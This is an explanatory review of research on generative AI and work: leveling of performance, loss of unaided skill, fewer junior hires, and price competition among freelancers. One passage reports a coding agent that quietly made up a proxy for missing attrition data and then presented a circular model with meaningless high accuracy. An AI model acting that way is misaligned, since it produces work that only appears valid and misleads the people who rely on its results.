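The kind of guidance probably matters. The concept map of the subject seemed to help, but the consultants who took a lesson on using GPT-4 did worst of all on the misleading case, perhaps because the lesson made them trust the AI more. David Holtz, one of the researchers in the Kenyan experiment, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice. But coaches would add to the cost, and much of the assistant's appeal is that it costs only a few dollars per owner. Otis and colleagues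 also say they don't know whether weaker owners could learn to choose better advice, or whether the problem lies in deeper differences in skill.

### Agents that carry out whole projects

An AI agent can carry out a project over many steps, such as analyzing a dataset and writing up the results. The user has less work to do but more to check, because the agent may have made a bad decision long before the user sees the result.

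Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, asked 20 professionals, including designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. A large American company had given this assignment to applicants for data science jobs, who had several days to do it without AI. The participants had 30 minutes and a coding agent.

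The data for the assignment didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out. When the researchers simply gave the assignment to an agent, it made up a substitute for the missing information and then built a model to predict that substitute from the same data it had used to create it. An equivalent mistake would be to label everyone who works late as a future leaver and then find that working late predicts leaving. The model's apparent accuracy of about 90 percent was therefore meaningless. Of the 15 participants who presented a trained model, 11 submitted one with this kind of flaw.

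Participants who left more to the agent completed more of the assignment but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Participants with more data science expertise tended to break the problem into parts and check the agent's assumptions, which left them less time to finish. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their work was no better.

An employer who looked only at how much each person finished might therefore conclude that agents let beginners catch up, but checking whether the models worked could lead to the opposite conclusion. The study can't show which group gained more from the agent, because nobody did the main assignment without one. It also had only 20 participants, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test. They cite earlier research in which AI narrowed differences when people had little time and widened them when time was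 unlimited. That makes sense if experts need time to find and fix the AI's mistakes.

Other recent evidence doesn't consistently show stronger workers gaining more from agents. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers* (2026) describes an industrial trial in which an agent didn't help robotics developers complete more tasks, work faster or build solutions that worked better. A major reason was inexperience with agents. Between the first and second day, the agent users partly caught up in code quality, but mostly not in how well their solutions worked. Some of the differences between users may therefore shrink with practice.

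*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review, discusses a trial in which AI slowed down experienced programmers working on code they knew well. It also reports that when doctors use AI to write up their notes, those who used to write them slowly save the most time. That looks like leveling again, and it fits the idea that filtering matters, because even a slow writer who has just seen the patient can probably spot a mistake in the notes.

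## What workers can do when the AI is taken away

People need knowledge of their own to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI might help them build that knowledge by giving them good examples to study, or it might prevent them from building it by doing the thinking for them. To find out which happens, researchers have to test people after taking the AI away.

David Autor and six Google employees tested this in a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Autor and co-author Tanya Rodchenko summarize the trial in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* (October 2026). Patent work suits this kind of test because a patent's wording determines what it protects, and other patent lawyers can grade that wording without knowing who wrote it.

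*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the trial, reports that 90 randomly chosen lawyers got a drafting assistant that Google was developing, while the other 43 kept using their ordinary legal software. The assistant could rewrite sentences, suggest new text, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. After roughly 10 days, and again after roughly 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for a made-up invention, and only the first group could use AI. Drafts by lawyers with the assistant were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Juniors, meaning lawyers with less than seven years' experience, improved more than seniors, so the drafting results are another case of leveling.

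At the end of the study, the lawyers had to correct a flawed patent draft without AI, which included catching words such as "must" and "essential" that can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Seniors who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, but their scores varied more, with more strong results and more weak ones.

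Autor told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", meaning that the assistant narrowed the gap in draft quality but widened the gap in unaided skill. His explanation is that only lawyers who already understood the work could use the assistant to improve their skills. A senior lawyer who rejects a suggestion usually knows what is wrong with it, while a junior might accept it and learn nothing or the wrong thing. That would fit the results from Kenya, where owners got similar advice but used it differently, though the trial didn't test the explanation directly.

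### How much 24 junior lawyers can show

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the unaided review. About a third of each group dropped out, so there is no sign that using the assistant made people more likely to leave. But only 24 of the 91 were juniors, and just 7 of those had worked without the assistant.

A rough calculation shows why this matters. If scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between a group of n people and a group of m people is

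√(1/n + 1/m)

With 7 juniors in one group and 17 in the other, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.45 standard deviations, and the usual margin of error is twice that, or 0.9. The assistant could therefore have helped juniors as much as it helped seniors, or harmed them by the same amount, and the trial could easily have missed it. For the 22 seniors without the assistant and the 45 with it, the margin is about 0.5, slightly more than their measured gain. The researchers' estimates may be more precise than this simple comparison. But the claim that AI widens the skill gap depends on a difference between seniors and juniors, and the trial had too few juniors to establish one.

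The seniors' gain might also reflect practice at spotting typical AI mistakes rather than better legal judgment. An AI had written the flawed draft, and these lawyers had spent three months correcting AI text.

The original plan was more ambitious. Autor (2025), in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, registered a trial with up to 350 participants, who would review drafts at the beginning and end. The first review would have let the researchers measure how much each lawyer improved. According to the plan, the AI group was twice as large as the other partly because of "Google product user acquisition goals".

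Google paid for the trial and supplied the assistant, and all the firms drafted patents for Google. These ties are a good reason to want an independent repeat, although the result for juniors does not favor the product. A longer trial would also help because, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, three months can't show what happens over a career.

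### Finishing a task without learning from it

Other experiments have also found that AI improved beginners' work without improving their unaided skill. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 Boston Consulting Group consultants data science problems that the firm would normally have passed to a specialist. Some had GPT-4 and brief training in using it. The rest learned to use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and similar resources. The researchers chose problems that GPT-4 couldn't solve alone, so nobody could just paste in its answer.

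In a study by Wiles and colleagues, consultants with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on coding than those without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on prediction. GPT-4 users who already had some coding skills matched professional data scientists on coding and statistics. But when everyone then answered technical questions without AI, there was no evidence that the GPT-4 group knew more. The researchers compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. The GPT-4 group was also worse at guessing which problems GPT-4 could solve, which is worrying if they are supposed to supervise it.

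Consultants who struggled with the problems on their own seem to have learned about as much as those who solved them with AI help, so this result doesn't show that AI harmed learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did find that engineers learned less when they used AI. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them juniors, to build two features using Trio, a set of ready-made Python code that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. On a quiz taken minutes later without AI, the engineers who had used it averaged 50 percent, and those who had coded by hand averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

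The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check what an AI writes. Engineers without AI probably did better on these questions because they had run into more errors and had to fix them. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this kind of effort "productive struggle" and argues that expertise depends on it.

But some people who used AI learned a lot. Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin work, sorted them by how they had used it:

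| What they did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
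| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The seven engineers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI, who took around 25 minutes. These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant. Curious engineers may have asked more questions and learned more, so telling a less curious colleague to ask questions might not have the same effect.

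### When people keep some of the gain

In Argentina, less-educated participants kept a little of what they had gained with AI. After Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away, they asked everyone to explain the root cause of the business problem and recall some details. Less-educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. This is small compared with their gain of 1.242 standard deviations with the assistant, though the two tests measured different things. They still scored 0.200 standard deviations below more-educated participants who had also had the assistant.

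Effort mattered here too. People who used the assistant heavily wrote good replies whether or not they put in much work themselves. Only people who both used it heavily and kept working on the problem did much better on the follow-up questions. As with the engineers, people chose how hard to work, so this is a correlation. Some may also have just remembered an answer the assistant gave them a few minutes earlier.

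The study of support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond is stronger evidence of learning at work, because the agents had used their AI assistant for months. During unexpected outages, agents who had been using it were still faster than before they got it, and the improvement was larger among those who had followed its suggestions closely. In the coding experiment, by contrast, the people who left most to the AI learned least. The difference may be that a support agent who follows a suggestion still has to read it, send it and deal with the customer's reply, and similar problems come up repeatedly.

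Outages show how well these agents do without AI suggestions for a short time, but not how well they would have done if they had spent the same months learning from colleagues.

Students can also benefit from AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 210 undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the advantage was about the same a week later. Only 16 percent used AI to draft text, while 44 percent used it to explain difficult ideas. On average, students with access spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information. However, students with access also broke the rules more often during the test, which may have raised their scores.

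Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students who used AI early in a legal analysis did better later, even without it. The researchers hadn't expected this.

What the AI did for people helps reconcile these results. People often learned something when it explained things, but often didn't when it did the work they were supposed to be learning. The kind of test probably matters too, since an explanation can teach the facts about gene editing in half an hour, but finding errors in unfamiliar code takes practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise concludes that the outcome depends heavily on how people interact with the AI, and that nobody has shown AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

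An employer might not notice if AI were weakening its workers' skills. Companies routinely record how much work people finish, but rarely test what those people could do without their software. In the patent trial, a firm that judged its juniors only by their drafts would have concluded that they were doing very well.

### Experts who get out of practice

People can also lose skills they already have. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes this "deskilling" of experts from cases where novices never become skilled.

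The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at Polish clinics that had started using AI to point out suspicious growths during some examinations. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. If the patients were otherwise similar, the doctors missed adenomas in about 6 more patients out of every 100.

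The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to point things out. But the study didn't assign examinations at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload might also have changed. The finding also applies only to doctors working without a tool they would normally have. If clinics used AI in every examination and found more adenomas that way than doctors do alone, patients could still be better off, even though the doctors would be worse at noticing what the AI missed.

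### Who becomes the next expert?

Experts who lose a skill can practice it again, but if too few people ever learned it, training more takes years. Lawyers review contracts for years before they advise clients, and consultants spend years on analysis before they advise executives. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, call such entry-level tasks "the curriculum" through which workers build skills. In a survey reported by WashU, most workers agreed that routine tasks help prepare junior staff for more advanced work.

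AI might interrupt this training even for juniors who have jobs, by doing the part of the work that used to teach them. It might also lead companies to hire fewer juniors. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that hiring of young Americans has fallen in occupations highly exposed to AI.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, uses a model to explain why companies would cut off their own supply of experts. In the model, novices do routine tasks for experts and accept low pay because they pick up tacit knowledge by working beside them. When a machine becomes cheaper than a novice, the expert switches to the machine. The training might be worth more to the novice than the expert saves by switching, but novices have no savings, so they can't pay the expert to keep them on. Experts therefore automate more than is good for society.

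Ide also estimates what this could cost. The fall in long-run economic growth, in percentage points a year, is

100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here g is the growth rate without AI, a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over, x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, θ measures how much experts differ in that knowledge, and T is the number of years people spend as novices and then again as experts. Ide sets g at 2 percent, x at 65 percent, θ at 0.5 and T at 20 years. With these values, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points if AI takes over 5 percent of entry-level tasks, and by about 0.35 points if it takes over 30 percent.

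In this larger case, if AI also gave a one-time 7 percent boost to output, Ide calculates that the benefit would disappear within 20 years and that output would be about 14 percent lower by 2100 than without AI. This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that AI only automates entry-level work and that the work it takes over would have taught people something. It also leaves out any effect of AI on innovation, which could easily be larger than the loss.

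In Ide's model, AI advisers help experts who learned too little as novices, but the prospect of having an adviser later gives novices less reason to learn.

Afrouzi and colleagues describe a different reason for too little training. Workers can take their skills to other companies in the same industry, so a company that leaves tasks for beginners pays for training that benefits its competitors. No single worker can offer a pay cut large enough to change how much a company automates. If people can learn a lot on the job, the same economy can then settle into either of two conditions:

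- With high learning, companies automate less of the entry-level work. Beginners become skilled managers, who use AI to create new tasks, and the next beginners learn from those. Cheaper AI makes this work better.
- With low learning, companies automate most entry-level work and few people become skilled. Cheaper AI makes this worse, until beginners may learn nothing at work.

In the model, total output and people's expected lifetime welfare are higher when learning is high, but company profits are about the same, so employers would have little reason to notice a problem. Entry-level wages could be misleading, because they are higher when learning is low. A beginner would then earn more at first but have less chance of a good career.

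A general tax on AI could backfire because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks. Afrouzi and colleagues instead favor a tax on the profits from automating existing tasks and a subsidy for maintaining and creating new ones.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, are more optimistic that a shortage of experts would correct itself. In their model, AI lets a company's existing staff finish all its tasks, so the company stops hiring juniors. Some years later it runs short of seniors and has to recruit many juniors at once. People who start looking for work during the freeze are a "lost cohort", while those who come after have unusually good prospects.

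In the long run, the company must replace the seniors who leave. If a share s of seniors and a share j of juniors leave each year, and a share q of juniors learn enough to be promoted, the numbers are stable when

juniors per senior = s / [(1 − j) × q]

If 10 percent of seniors and 20 percent of juniors leave, and 5 percent of juniors learn enough to become seniors, the company needs 2.5 juniors for every senior. Making everyone twice as productive leaves this ratio unchanged, because productivity doesn't appear in the formula. But if AI tripled the rate at which juniors learn, the company would need only about 0.8 juniors per senior. A tool that helps the juniors who get hired could therefore permanently reduce the number of junior jobs relative to senior ones.

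The models differ mainly in what happens when experts become scarce. In Friebel and colleagues' model, companies respond by hiring juniors, who still learn from their work. If AI has taken over the tasks they would have learned from, hiring more of them may not help. The patent trial is too small to show which view is closer to the truth. All three models assume that employers will still need experienced people, which becomes less certain as AI gets better at judgment as well as routine work.

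### What a worker can take to another job

Unaided skill also affects bargaining power, although none of these experiments measured wages or job offers, so what follows is inference. In the earlier example of two support agents, a beginner paid $6 a case earned $12 an hour alone and $16.20 with the company's assistant. If the only other employer has no assistant, the beginner would earn $12 an hour there, so a threat to leave would not be very convincing. If the beginner had learned enough from the assistant to solve 2.4 cases an hour without it, the other job would pay $14.40 an hour, and the current employer would have to offer more.

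This applies most to tools only one employer has, such as an assistant trained on a company's own customer chats. A worker who relies on a chatbot anyone can buy can be just as productive elsewhere, but so can every other applicant.

People who can check the AI's work may be in a stronger position, especially if few others are learning how. In one version of Friebel and colleagues' model, juniors who find a job during a hiring freeze earn more later because they compete with fewer seniors. A break in training could therefore raise the pay of people who are already experts or close to it, while hurting those who never got the chance to become experts.

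## Hiring, pay and freelance work since ChatGPT

Experiments with AI tools study people who already have the task, so they don't show whether employers still want to hire such people. To find that out, economists use payroll records, online résumés and job advertisements. The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted their occupations into fifths by AI exposure.

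They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations has grown by about 10 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment hardly shows in the total.

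The gap came from hiring, and it looks like employers froze recruitment rather than dismissing large numbers of workers. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed.

A general slowdown in hiring could cause some of this even without AI. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so many people enter them at 22 or later and depend on firms hiring at that time. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations that don't require a degree.

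Base pay has barely changed in response to generative AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs at every age. Starting pay for young hires showed no clear relationship with exposure. These figures leave out bonuses, commissions and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed, and employers are often slow to change wages. Still, this data doesn't show the pay compression that Wilmers expected from the leveling effect.

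### Book learning and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to compare how often people in each occupation hand tasks over to the model and how often they work on tasks with it. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. In occupations where people more often worked with the model, employment of workers in their forties grew by about 2 points more.

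One possible reason is that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from textbooks, than tacit knowledge. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. To test this explanation, the researchers scored occupations on codified knowledge by how much they require formal education and involve subjects such as mathematics and law. They scored tacit knowledge by how much occupations require experience and on-the-job training and involve activities such as coaching people and resolving conflicts.

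Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with a lot of codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations with a lot of tacit knowledge. Only the second result remains statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The evidence that experience protects workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that book learning puts them at risk.

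### Reasons to doubt the 19 percent

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't present the 19 percent as the effect of AI, and some of their checks weaken the case that AI caused it.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. After an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference was 9 points, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. In a second sample of firms it was 6 points, which could be due to chance. It isn't obvious which figure to prefer. If AI is good at the things universities teach, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, that could explain some of the difference, and the adjustment is needed.

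Early in the pandemic, employment of young workers in the exposed occupations also rose relative to the least exposed ones. By mid-2020 it was 13 points above its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were complete by November 2022. The remaining drop of about 17 points came after ChatGPT's release and is hard to explain as a return to normal.

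ADP's clients are not typical of the American economy either. From 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. So the pattern in white-collar industries looks real, but applying the 19 percent figure to all young Americans would be a mistake.

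Earlier versions of the paper emphasized estimates that compared occupations within the same firm, to rule out that young people in exposed jobs just happened to work for struggling companies. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new version, reports that these estimates still point in the same direction but are now more sensitive to technical choices.

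Explanations other than AI fit the evidence less well. The gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, and it barely changes after adjusting for how strongly interest rates affect each occupation. It also kept growing after interest rates peaked. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. The role of remote work is more disputed. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result with ADP's records.

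### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

A more direct approach is to find out which firms use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) did this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, using online résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, which made up less than 4 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

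Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. In early 2023 it began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than at the other firms. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend. As in the ADP data, the decline came mainly from less hiring. Adopters lost fewer of their existing juniors than before and promoted slightly more of them.

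The decline began only months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those expectations were too high, some of the lost hiring could come back. Something else in early 2023 could also explain the timing, but the researchers found evidence against this. When they aligned firms by the date of their first advertisement for an AI specialist, adopters looked no different from other firms in the two years before that date and had 8 percent fewer juniors two years after it.

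In Denmark, by contrast, workers who used chatbots, even every day, earned no more and worked no fewer hours than similar workers who didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, software development, journalism and teaching, and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2 percent.

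Young people's employment also fell in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, but it fell no further at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. If AI reduces junior hiring only at the firms that adopt it, this is strong evidence against AI having caused the decline.

But AI could also reduce hiring at firms that don't adopt it. A small accounting firm might hire fewer trainees because its clients have started doing their own bookkeeping with a chatbot, or because it expects to automate the work next year. A comparison between adopters and other firms would miss both effects. The Danish comparison group also included AI users, since about 40 percent of workers at workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots had used one for work.

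The two studies also define adoption very differently. Most Danish employers in these occupations had some chatbot initiative, which could be as little as encouraging people to use one. The American adopters were the few firms committed enough to recruit a specialist. That commitment may explain why they changed their hiring more, or they may have been different kinds of firms. Labor law is a less likely explanation, because hiring and firing are about as cheap in Denmark as in the United States.

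The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now, and the American gap has grown since then. An effect too small to find in 2024 could be visible in 2026.

Several American studies have also found little or nothing. Hosseini and Lichtinger mention that Bharat Chandar and the Financial Times separately found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Chandar also worked on the ADP study, and the two results are compatible. The ADP data also show little difference when they include workers of all ages, and the monthly survey includes too few young people in each occupation to measure their employment precisely.

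In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues compared occupations within the same employers. They found that since ChatGPT came out, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 5.5 percent in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 has risen slightly. The decline among young workers is much smaller than in the American data, but the pattern by age is the same.

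### Helping novices and hiring fewer of them

It may seem odd that firms would hire fewer of the people whom AI helps most. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain this with a model in which juniors do a firm's simpler tasks and seniors do the harder ones. AI changes the number of juniors the firm needs in three ways:

- It takes over some junior tasks completely.
- It makes juniors faster at the tasks they still do.
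- It lets juniors take on some tasks that used to require a senior.

Suppose a firm employs ten juniors for 40 hours a week each, and the amount it sells stays the same.

| | Junior hours needed per week | Juniors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 400 | 10 |
| AI takes over a quarter of junior tasks | 300 | 7.5 |
| Juniors do the remaining tasks 25 percent faster | 240 | 6 |
| Juniors take on 40 hours of senior work | 280 | 7 |

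An experiment that gave these juniors one of their remaining tasks would correctly find that AI made them 25 percent more productive, but the firm now needs three fewer of them. If two juniors leave or get promoted each year, the firm can go from ten to seven in 18 months by not recruiting, without dismissing anyone. Everyone who already had a job would have a better tool and the same salary, but there would be no vacancies for the people who would have applied.

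The second step doesn't always reduce the number of juniors. In the model, the hours that a remaining task needs, as a multiple of what it needed before, are

ρ × (1 + δ)^(σ−1)

Here δ is the junior's gain in productivity, and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one task for another. The factor ρ is at most 1 and reflects the firm's shift toward the tasks that have become cheapest. If the firm needs its tasks in fixed proportions, σ is close to 0 and ρ is close to 1, so a 25 percent gain cuts juniors' hours by a fifth, as in the table. If σ is well above 1, the firm uses much more of the work that juniors now do cheaply, and their hours could rise.

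The leveling effect helps juniors get hired only through the third step: if AI improves juniors' work more than seniors' work, it becomes cheaper to give juniors some of the seniors' tasks. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of this in job advertisements. At firms that adopted AI, advertisements for junior jobs listed fewer of the tasks AI can do, but tasks typical of senior jobs did not replace them. As of early 2025, firms seem to have used AI more to do juniors' work than to give juniors harder work.

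The model holds the firm's sales constant, which is its most pessimistic assumption. If lower costs let the firm in the example sell 43 percent more, it would need all ten juniors again.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. This fits the idea that AI lowers entry barriers, though ambitious people may be more likely both to try new software and to change jobs. Too few workers moved to affect average earnings.

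### Freelancers compete more on price

Freelance marketplaces should show changes sooner than payrolls, because clients make a new hiring decision for every job. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied whether clients still care as much about skill. They used data on 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

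For each quarter, the researchers built a statistical model that predicted how many contracts a freelancer would get. The model used four kinds of information: freelancers' self-descriptions, their education and work history, their ratings and reviews, and their hourly rate. The researchers then calculated how much each kind added to the prediction.

After ChatGPT came out, the three kinds of information about skill became less important in exposed categories. In translation, the most exposed category, their combined contribution fell by 7.8 percent relative to a category with no exposure, and the contribution of price rose by 1.1 percent. In the last year of data, the fall was 10.1 percent and the rise was 1.8 percent.

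Siddiq and Zhang think clients now expect AI to make different freelancers' work more alike, so they choose the cheaper one. They call this commoditization, because it makes labor more like a standard product such as wheat. Distrust of well-written profiles, which anyone can now get a chatbot to write, would not fully explain the change, because education, work history and past ratings also lost importance, and those are harder to fake.

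These percentages don't directly measure what clients care about, because the four contributions are defined to add up to the predicted demand for a freelancer. Demand in the most exposed category fell by about 7 percent, so some of the contributions had to fall regardless of what clients cared about.

A second test is more convincing. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles got more contracts than those with weak ones. This advantage shrank everywhere, but by an additional 6 percent in the most exposed category, and by an additional 10 percent there in the last year. Demand also shifted from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones, by 3 percent over the whole period, which could be due to chance, and by a clearer 8 percent in the last year.

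This is a kind of leveling, but it happened mostly because the stronger freelancers lost more. If strong and weak profiles are equally common in exposed and unexposed categories, the estimates imply that demand in the most exposed category fell by about 10 percent for the stronger half of freelancers and about 4 percent for the weaker half.

Siddiq and Zhang saw profiles and hourly rates only as they stood in March 2026, so they couldn't measure whether freelancers had cut their prices. Their sample also included only people who had worked on the platform in 2022, which leaves out anyone who joined later. Knowledge at Wharton describes another study, of 312,143 freelancers on a large platform, in which total earnings and contracts held steady after ChatGPT while many new freelancers joined. If the same total is split among more people, each earns less on average.

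Beginners thus seem to have had opposite experiences in ordinary employment and on freelance platforms. A manager decides whether to create a junior position, but anyone can open a freelance account and offer a lower price.

Working faster may not help a freelancer for long. A designer who charges $40 for a four-hour job earns $10 an hour. If AI cuts the job to one hour and the price stays the same, the designer earns $40 an hour. But a client who uses the same software knows how long the job takes and may offer $10. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes this problem, based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Most of them used generative AI, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people.

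*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites Upwork's own research, in which small jobs that consist of getting AI to produce something have become more common but pay less. Demand is also growing for more complex projects, including supervising AI and correcting its mistakes. Freelancers who can do this work may face less price competition as long as AI needs correcting.

### Which tasks AI takes

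Under Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise, pay rises when machines take over an occupation's easy tasks and falls when they take over its hard ones. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested this for generative AI with hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), advertisements fell by an average of 6.1 percent in occupations where AI could automate many tasks. As predicted, wages rose where AI could do the routine part of the job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialized part.

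The researchers cite junior software engineers as an example of falling wages. But in ADP's records, the base pay of software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, although the difference had shrunk by 2026. Both findings could be right if firms mostly stopped hiring their lowest-paid beginners, because average pay among the remaining young developers would then rise even if each new job paid less.

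Job advertisements fell more in countries with strict employment protection. The researchers think firms there hesitate to hire people they may not need in a few years, because they would be hard to dismiss. This supports the idea that expectations about AI already affect hiring, before AI can do the work. Laws meant to protect workers could also make it harder for beginners to find a job.

AI can also raise the employment of low-skilled workers, as the economist Gustavo de Souza found with AI used in production in Brazil. The theory would predict this if the software made machines easier to operate.

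### Polarization or seniority?

None of this has yet caused mass unemployment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. But layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs if firms mainly adjust by not hiring, and neither figure includes a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a shop.

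So far this doesn't look much like job polarization, because the divide is mostly between new and established workers within the same occupations. In the ADP data, the most exposed occupations as a whole have grown only slightly more slowly than average. If AI were simply replacing those occupations, older workers in them should be losing jobs too.

The labor market could still polarize. Young people's employment is growing in occupations including cleaning, care and manual work. If graduates who can't get office jobs end up in badly paid work and stay there, the gap between age groups would become a wage gap that lasts for decades.

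Experience also seems to protect some workers less than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations with few graduates, employment in the more and less AI-exposed jobs diverged for workers up to age 30, not just for the youngest. Many of these exposed jobs, such as bank teller and bookkeeping clerk, are routine office jobs that earlier computers had already made less common, so generative AI may continue that decline.

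An established position has offered even less protection on Upwork, where the freelancers with the best records lost the most demand. Siddiq and Zhang point out that freelance work consists of separate jobs with clearly defined results, which makes freelancers' work easier to compare. Even a translator with a thousand good reviews is mostly selling the next translation, while a senior employee also knows the company's customers, its old mistakes and whom to ask, which a competitor with a chatbot can't easily offer.

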